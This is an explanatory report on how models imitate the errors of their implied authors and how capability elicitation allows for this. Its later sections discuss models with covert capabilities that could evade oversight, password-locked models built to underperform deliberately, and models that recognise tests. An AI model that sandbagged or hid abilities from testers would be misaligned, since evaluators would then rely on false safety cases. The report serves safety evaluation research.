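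The unwanted output was offensive language, personal information and Python code that broke a style guide. The experiment shows that a label can select a writing style. But code can follow a style guide and still not work, so we can't conclude that a label for correctness would have removed Codex's bugs.

### Ratings above any human's

Chess models receive a quality label with every game, namely the player's rating. The highest of Maia-2's rating categories covers everyone from 2000 up, so a user cannot ask it for a grandmaster. Allie and Maia-3 accept a number instead. They learn one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and blend them according to the rating k:

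e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong).

In Allie, the weak vector represents a rating of 500 and the strong one 3000, so the weak vector's weight at rating k is γ = (3000 − k)/2500. Zhang and colleagues chose blending because a separate input for every rating would leave too few games for each and would not reflect that players rated 1500 and 1505 are almost equally good. In Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues set the two endpoints at 0 and 5000. A rating of 2500 is therefore an equal mix of the two vectors in Maia-3, while in Allie the strong vector makes up four-fifths of the mix.

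The strongest humans are rated around 3000, so training never uses Maia-3's strong vector unmixed. Human games constrain the line between the two vectors only within the range of human ratings. Requesting a rating of 4000 extends that line to a point where the model's predictions have never been tested against games.

Within the range of the data, the rating works as intended. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* examined positions where a player could attack the king and queen at once. Of the moves in each position that would leave a piece free to be captured, it tracked the most likely one. When the stated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the probability of that move fell by more than half if the piece was a pawn, knight or rook, and by a third if it was a bishop.

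Maia-3 responds erratically to the rating it is given near the top of the range. Carlson tested three positions, raising the rating from 2400 to 3200. In an opening and an endgame position, the predictions at 3200 differed only slightly from those at 2600. In a middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 65% to 27%. Carlson blames the training data, which contain equal numbers of games from each 100-point band up to 2600 and the same number from all higher ratings combined. Three positions are too few to show how common such drops are, but Maia-3's accuracy at predicting strong players' moves also falls where data are scarce, from 62.9% for players rated 2700 to 2800 to 59.8% for those rated 2900 to 3000. The project's website, Maia Chess, advertises ratings only from 600 to 2600.

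A high rating label can also reflect computer play rather than human skill. Carlson checked the accounts behind high-rated Lichess games and found that declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, such as by cheating, made at least 76% of the moves in the raw data at ratings above 3000. Between 1000 and 2500, they made almost none. If developers leave these games in the training data, a model asked to play at a rating of 3100 is mostly imitating computers. It might well play better, but only because the games with that label contain better play.

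Carlson measured predictions rather than game results. The closest evidence on strength is Allie, which needed search to match 2500-rated players even though its data includes that rating, because a rating label cannot replace the calculation that search provides. Users may also misjudge what a high rating does, because CSSLab's *Maia-3* software lets them set the rating and the temperature separately. A player who raises the rating and lowers the temperature could easily credit the rating with an improvement that came from the temperature.

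### Asking for a score

A model can also use the result as its label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Decision Transformer*, using records of video games and simulated robots. At each step, their model receives the total reward still to come in that record, the current situation and what came before, and predicts the next action. A user first gives it the total they want. If they ask for 100 points and the model earns 30, it next predicts the action of a player who will earn another 70.

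The model earned higher rewards when asked for higher rewards. In the video game Seaquest, even requests above the highest total in its data helped somewhat. A request beyond the data can therefore succeed, depending on whether the pattern learned from lower scores continues at higher ones.

The method has a known weakness when rewards depend on luck. Suppose that a player can take 5 points for certain or gamble on a 10% chance of 10 points, and that half the recorded players chose each option. By the same rule as before,

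p(action | situation, total) ∝ p(action | situation) · p(total | situation, action).

Everyone in the records who scored 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 points always gambles. It averages 1 point, whereas asking it for 5 would earn 5 every time. Although the records are accurate about what high scorers did, they aren't evidence that doing the same will produce a high score.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analysed this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Their solution is to group similar records and label each with its group's average reward, so that one player's luck no longer counts as skill. A chess rating also reduces the effect of luck, because it summarises results over many games. A model conditioned on "the player won this game" would learn from some bad moves that the opponent failed to punish, but this happens much less when the model is conditioned on a high rating.

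*When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for the method to be reliable. Outcomes must be nearly deterministic, and the requested total must occur often enough in the data from the same starting point. Because of the second condition, the method can miss some improvements that look easy. If one recorded player scored 10 points in the first half of a game and none in the second, and another did the reverse, the data contain everything needed to score 20. But no record has a total of 20, so the model has no example of how a player with that total begins. Methods that estimate the value of each situation separately can combine the two good halves.

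### Sources and scores in pretraining

Most web text has no rating, but its address can serve as a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training (2025)* describes placing each document's source before its text during pretraining. The researchers also replaced the addresses with random strings to test whether their meaning mattered. They tried topic labels too, which worked about as well as sources. They concluded that labels help by grouping related documents. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may just organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

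*URLs Help, Topics Guide (2025)* found that a model trained with web addresses in its data needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and broad labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs (2025)* found that the quality scores had been too coarse. A finer score also cut the data needed from 100 billion tokens to 60 billion, but combining it with the address brought no further gain.

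These savings are in training, so they don't show what happens when a user requests a good source. *Beyond URLs* also tried putting labels after the document, where the model must predict them and cannot use them to predict the text. Models with some of these labels still matched the ordinary model with 80 billion tokens. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from learning about quality or subject matter, with no selection involved.

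The first of these papers did test requests. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less harmful, and starting one with an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved its answers to common-knowledge questions. Since the second address was invented, the model must have responded to the words in it. This supports the idea that a model trained to predict text leaves some of its knowledge unused unless something indicates a well-informed source.

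### "You are an expert"

Most users make the request in words. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on nine post-trained models and 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. The prompts either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Because this range combines both outcomes, it doesn't show how often the prompts improved accuracy.

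Llama-3.1-70B had the best result. When the prompt named an expert in the question's own field, such as ancient history, the model improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. When the prompt named a very narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Stating a higher level of education had inconsistent effects.

Irrelevant details in a prompt could affect accuracy more than expertise did. Telling a model that it had a particular name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the most damaging of several names or colours for each task, so chance alone would produce some drop, but it is unlikely to explain one that large. An expert prompt can therefore change a model's accuracy without the model using the information about expertise.

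Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded out of 10, expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the description makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. For models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a random persona helped about as much as the matching expert, so most of the gain came from having more text in the prompt.

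Telling small reasoning models what role to play barely changes their accuracy. Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, gave three of them 1,568 school exam questions, from elementary level to A-level. With no role, the models answered 89.0%, 91.6% and 85.9% correctly. When told only what role to play, they stayed within about a point of these scores on average, and their accuracy was nearly the same in the roles of kindergartener and university teacher. The high starting scores left little room for improvement, but the teacher role gained almost none of the remaining 8 to 14 points.

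Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and more realistic requests in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote a version of each task without the role. They also added rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how scores changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

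| Model | Correctness | Expert depth | Following the added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Correctness scores rose in seven of the eight models, a more favorable result for expert prompts than the other studies found. However, a language model judged correctness against a checklist, without an answer key, so an answer that covered more points in a professional manner could score higher without being more accurate. Ji and colleagues report that the gains in depth remained after they controlled for length.

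The loss in following rules is larger, and it is more certain because a program checked whether the rules were followed. It may be a side effect of imitation: cardiologists use commas when they write guidelines, so a model that imitates a cardiologist more closely is more likely to break a ban on commas. Or the role might just distract the model from its other instructions. Assigning an irrelevant role would help separate these explanations, since distraction would make the model break rules then too.

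### Why the request adds little after post-training

The skill-inference model from the start of this report explains why a base model and a post-trained one should respond differently. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it imitates experts and 50% when it imitates novices. A base model that assigns both equal probability gets 70% right, and a convincing sign of expertise raises that to 90%. If post-training has already made the model answer as an expert 98% of the time, it starts at 89.2%, and the same sign can add only 0.8 points.

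This explanation fits the flat results of Sarapat and colleagues and the skill vector's small benefit to Karvonen's model in ordinary games. It does not explain the losses on MMLU, which look more like interference from the extra text. It still needs a direct test, because none of the four role-prompt studies compared a post-trained model with its own base version.

A claim of expertise may also be weak evidence of it. In ordinary text, people who say they are experts are not always right, while a page of careful work is hard to fake. The Codex experiment with buggy examples is consistent with this, because correct examples helped the model more than an instruction to write correct code did.

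## How should tests of a model's abilities allow for imitated error?

A tester who relied only on the instruction would therefore have underestimated Codex. Testers use capability elicitation to avoid such underestimates. Before recording what a model can and cannot do, they try to get its best performance by changing the prompt, the sampling method, the model's weights or its internal activations.

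### Why safety decisions depend on measured ability

A model can cause a catastrophe only if it has the ability to, so developers can cite limited ability as evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight that would catch such behaviour. Later claims depend on this one because Anthropic treats the lack of observed severe misconduct as evidence that there is little of it, and that inference fails if a model can misbehave unseen.

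METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October, with Beth Barnes, whose 2021 post discussed the Codex definition, among the reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on the limited capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

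A mistake in measuring ability directly weakens a safety case that rests mostly on limited ability. The margin for such a mistake may also be small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

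Imitated error could lead a tester to underestimate a model's ability. Suppose a tester sets a model to work on a small project full of careless code, and the model writes careless code too. The tester concludes that the model is a weak programmer. A company then uses it on a well-kept project, where the surrounding code implies a skilled author, and the model does better than the tester expected.

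If the model imitated an equally weak programmer in testing and in use, its low test score would still be a good forecast of what it does in use, though not of what it could do. Relying on that score becomes dangerous when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, or when somebody finds a prompt that the testers missed.

### Prompts, temperature and repeated attempts

The main elicitation methods remove different kinds of error.

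| Method | Unlucky samples and drift | Reproduced errors | Incapacity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instructions and examples | Little effect, unless the tester also removes earlier mistakes | Removes those that depend on the implied author | Remain, unless the examples teach the skill |
| Lower temperature, or voting over many attempts | Removes many | Removes scattered errors but strengthens shared ones | Remain |
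| Many attempts and a reliable checker | Removes most | Removes them if the better answer sometimes appears | Remain, though lucky guesses can pass |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Removes some | Often removes them | May remove them by teaching |
| Changes to internal activations | Little effect | Removes some | May remove a few |

Good worked examples in the prompt address reproduced errors most directly, because they change whom the model appears to be imitating. They should solve different problems from the one in the test, so that they give no hints about it. For a post-trained model, they are a better first choice than a stated claim of expertise, which adds little. The tester should also remove flawed material from the prompt, including the model's own earlier mistakes.

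Sampling at a low temperature or taking a vote among many answers removes scattered errors but reinforces shared ones, as top-choice play does in chess. A misconception that appears in 70% of a model's answers will almost certainly win a vote among a hundred of them.

Sampling several answers and checking each one avoids this problem. If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, ten attempts will include it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This method suits programming tasks because automatic tests can pick out a program that works. On a question with four options, however, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. The tester therefore has to compare the result with random guessing, or use tasks on which guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

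One success in many attempts matters more for some risks than for others. A person misusing a model to write a program can rerun the model until the program works. A model trying to undermine its developer might be caught after the first failure, so its reliability on a single attempt matters more.

Changing Maia-2's activations has recovered strong moves, but this method requires access to the network and a way to find the right features or direction. The changes also have to be small enough not to damage the model's other abilities.

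### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a way to get much more out of a base model without training it. Their method, power sampling, resembles a lower temperature but applies to complete answers. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives to an entire answer y, the method aims to draw answers with probabilities

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α,

where a larger α favours the likeliest answers more strongly. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary sampling.

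Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, so it can lead to a different choice than power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first has a probability of 44% and leads to one solution. The second has a probability of 56% and leads to two solutions, each with an overall probability of 28%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two beginnings and rescales them, so the first drops from 44% to 38%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the three complete solutions instead. The first beginning then has a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 and the second 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so the first rises to 55% after rescaling.

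The first beginning leads to the most likely complete solution, and only power sampling favours it. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, because some early steps look promising on average but lead only to solutions that are each unlikely.

Calculating these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible, so Karan and Du use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It tends to keep whichever version the model gives a higher probability, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block. On the mathematics problems, this process generates about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

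Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding the ones that succeed. They used a standard version, GRPO, on mathematics problems. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Short programming problems | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
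| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning gained 28.9 points over ordinary sampling, and power sampling gained 25.2 without training. Lowering the temperature alone gained 19.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on sharpening whole answers. In programming, which the training had not covered, power sampling did better than the trained model.

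The difference was larger for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Power sampling raised its programming score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while training on mathematics lowered it to 13.4%. This comparison overstates the advantage of power sampling, because the training had evidently damaged the model's programming. Karan and Du also group Phi-3.5-mini-instruct with the base models, although it had already been through post-training.

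Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied, even as it made right answers more frequent. When Karan and Du gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B many attempts at each mathematics problem, the trained version's success rate levelled off, while power sampling kept improving and eventually matched ordinary sampling from the base model. They cite earlier studies in which base models overtook their trained versions when both had enough attempts. A tester who samples only the trained model could therefore miss problems that its base model sometimes solves.

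Power sampling does not always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried it with another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Power sampling solved 13.75% of the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 13.33% for top-choice answering, and 10.00% of the 90 earlier problems, compared with 11.11%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 22.4% with power sampling, and about twice as many responses ended in repetition. These low scores suggest that the model lacked the ability to solve most of the problems, which no rule for choosing among its answers can supply.

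Later versions focus on the points where the model is least certain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up that shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, restarts the text where the next token is hard to predict, since these points are likely to be real decisions. The paper reports better results than restarting at random points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the same kind of uncertainty to skip whole blocks that need no revision.

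Sharpening, like any method that relies on the model's own probabilities, is limited in how well it can deal with imitated error. Karan and Du found that sharpening with α = 4 worked best, and they note that the most likely answer is not necessarily the best one. If a prompt full of a beginner's work makes a beginner's mistake the most likely continuation, sharpening makes that mistake even more likely. Their benchmarks contain plain questions with no flawed work in the prompt, so the large gains came mostly from removing unlucky and scattered errors.

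### Restoring ability with demonstrations

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also remove errors that the model is very likely to make. To measure how well this works, a tester needs a model whose full ability is already known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training a strong language model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like the stated rating in Maia-2. Without the password, the model is designed to deliberately make many of the weaker model's errors on problems that it could otherwise solve.

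Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing one. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to representative inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers. Their idea of a reasonable prompt resembles Barnes's rule, under which a tester may ask the model to translate as a professional would but may not paste in a dictionary.

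The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the gap this closed. The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a program, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of the weaker models had 1 billion.

On the three tasks that call for a written answer, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the missing performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole written answer carries more information than a choice of letter. A label with four options carries at most two bits, so 300 labels carry at most 600 bits.

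Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Demonstrations in mathematics could restore performance in programming, and vice versa, even when the researchers had locked the two with different passwords. Generalisation was less consistent across the subjects in MMLU. Demonstrations from a field that had played no part in the locking were not very effective, which matters for testers who want to train a model on a harmless substitute for dangerous material.

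Fine-tuning failed to restore full performance in several cases:

- **Weak demonstrations.** After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations did not help.
- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** When explaining faulty programs, the models improved quickly but never reached their performance with the password, even with good reference answers.
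- **No demonstrations and a very weak starting point.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that almost never found a right answer.

The last failure follows from how such training works. In one of the methods, the model writes 640 answers per round and trains on the best 64. If one in a thousand of its answers is right, a round has a 47% chance of containing at least one right answer. If one in ten thousand is right, the chance is 6%, so most rounds contain no right answer to reward.

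Imitation added late in training may be superficial and easy to remove with a little more training, whereas an imitation-trained model learns whom to imitate from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on an artificial task, with the password in place throughout. These networks needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that had first learned the task properly, but the amount was still small. The researchers also warn that real models may depend on their context in far more complicated ways than on a password, and that an ability they have never practised may be harder to bring out.

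In 2024, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to measure its dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues think that a low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety, because weak demonstrations left a large gap in their own experiments.

### How much of a weak teacher's error does a strong model copy?

Weak demonstrations are sometimes all that testers have, especially if a model can do things that no person can demonstrate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a strong base model on the labels of a weaker model, errors included, and then measured how much of the difference between them it had recovered:

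share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied all of the teacher's errors would recover none of that gap.

The students consistently did better than their teachers but fell well short of the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when an extra term in the loss rewarded confident answers, even where they disagreed with the teacher's. Results were poorer on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

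How much a student copied its teacher's errors depended on how easily it could predict them. If a teacher mislabels reviews at random, the student cannot learn which ones the teacher will get wrong, and the simplest pattern in the labels is still the true one. If the teacher calls every sarcastic review positive, a capable student can learn that rule too. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Students could still begin to fit the errors as training went on, so stopping earlier would sometimes have given better results.

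*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports both points with theory. Its upper and lower bounds on the student's error show that an inaccurate or badly calibrated teacher limits how well the student can perform, and that the student should not train for too long. Under certain assumptions, the student also outperforms the teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. This guaranteed gain is zero for a student that reproduces its teacher exactly.

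The Llama 7B result fits this pattern, and Greenblatt and colleagues likewise suggest that Llama's errors may have been too hard for the locked models to imitate in full. A score obtained with flawed demonstrations is therefore a minimum estimate of a model's ability. It is likely to be furthest below the model's true ability when the people who wrote the demonstrations share a misconception, because a strong model can learn that kind of error.

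### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to make the opposite mistake, crediting the original model with a skill that was learned from the fine-tuning examples. Password-locked models avoid this problem because the researchers know what each model can do with the password. For an ordinary model, several comparisons can help.

Donoway and colleagues' measure captures how much the model had to absorb from the training. A single program is enough to show a model what standard of work to produce, but far too little to teach it programming.

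Researchers can also test the model on material that the demonstrations do not cover. If geometry examples improve a model's algebra, the model cannot have learned the algebra from them. The examples may still have taught it a general habit, such as checking each step, so the two tasks should share as little method as possible.

Testers can also replace the good demonstrations with uninformative ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weak model they already imitated. These answers were no better than the locked models' own, yet accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Gains of that size after ordinary fine-tuning therefore need not come from the quality of the demonstrations.

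Testers can also check the result by fine-tuning a weaker model that they believe lacks the skill. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the accuracy of the model under test from 20% to 70%, and that the same training raises the weaker model's accuracy from 20% to 30%. The training itself may then account for about 10 of the 50 points gained by the model under test. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may learn faster from the same examples.

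Testers can sample the original model many times before any further training. If it sometimes produces the right answer, training may only have made that answer more frequent. If it never does in thousands of attempts, it becomes more likely that training taught the model the answer, although a strong tendency to repeat a shared error could also keep the right answer from appearing.

The distinction between teaching a model a skill and eliciting one it already has matters more for some risks than for others. Someone who has a model's weights can do both, so for that kind of misuse the tester should count any skill that a little training can add, even though Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing an ability deliberately excludes such skills. The distinction matters much more when the tester wants to know whether a model could undermine its developer's oversight today, using only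 what it has already learned.

### What evaluators ask for

Developers have known for some time that prompting alone can fail to reveal a model's abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues cite policies from 2023 and 2024 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. In recent accounts of its own work, METR emphasizes access to the model and several kinds of evidence more than any fixed procedure for eliciting abilities.

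In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper bound without more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared some further evidence.

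Outside tests played a smaller part for Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with background knowledge of earlier models. METR added a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. Visible reasoning can help identify an imitated error, for example if the model works out the right answer and then gives a worse one that suits its role. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can also err without writing down why.

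When tests can no longer measure a model's ability, developers can ask their staff to judge it, but this method has weaknesses too. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Surveys have an advantage over benchmarks because employees see the model do realistic work. But employees use their own prompts and habits, and if these fail to elicit an ability, the survey could underestimate the model.

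The whole field now has a problem with running out of hard tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a method that hid half of a model's horizon would make the model look less than four months behind its true level. That delay matters when a developer compares new models with a fixed threshold, because its models could pass the threshold in that time.

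Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty in its August report, whose listed limitations include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Both limitations concern a model that behaves differently under observation. Imitated weakness could lower a score even if the model did not recognise the test, so testers would have to look for it separately, by changing the author's implied skill while keeping the task the same.

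### Does this matter after heavy reinforcement learning?

The strongest current models probably make few imitated errors. They have had a great deal of training that rewards success, and copying a bug lowers the reward whenever the tests catch it, so training should make them less likely to imitate careless authors. They can also reason at length, which removed the effect of earlier mistakes in the running-total experiment. Telling post-trained models to act as experts has only a small effect, which fits this view.

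However, in Karan and Du's experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics left some of the model's programming ability unused, since power sampling got more correct programs from the version without that training. The model had 7 billion parameters and was trained this way in only one subject, so the result is a poor guide to models trained on a wide range of tasks. But even broad training rewards only what somebody can score. Where nobody can easily tell a good answer from an ordinary one, the model may still rely largely on what people usually do.

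Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. If it mainly sharpens what the base model already did, imitation still determines which solutions are available, and reinforcement learning may fail to bring out some abilities, as it did with the locked models that never found a right answer in mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes the contribution in its subtitle as "a few decisions the base model would not make", which suggests a small but real change to the base model's behaviour.

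The case against imitated error seems stronger for programming and mathematics with checkable answers, where it probably causes less underestimation of ability than a shortage of hard tasks does. The case is less certain for open-ended work. METR observed that Mythos 5, on a research task, chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The model could have imitated these mistakes, since people make them too and a reward for the final result may do little to correct them. It is equally possible that the model cannot judge research well.

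A controlled version of the task could show which of the two explanations is right, which METR's observation cannot. Testers could give the model the same assignment twice, once after a careful researcher's notes on an unrelated project and once after a careless researcher's notes. If the careful notes led to much better choices, a score from the assignment without notes would understate what the model can do.
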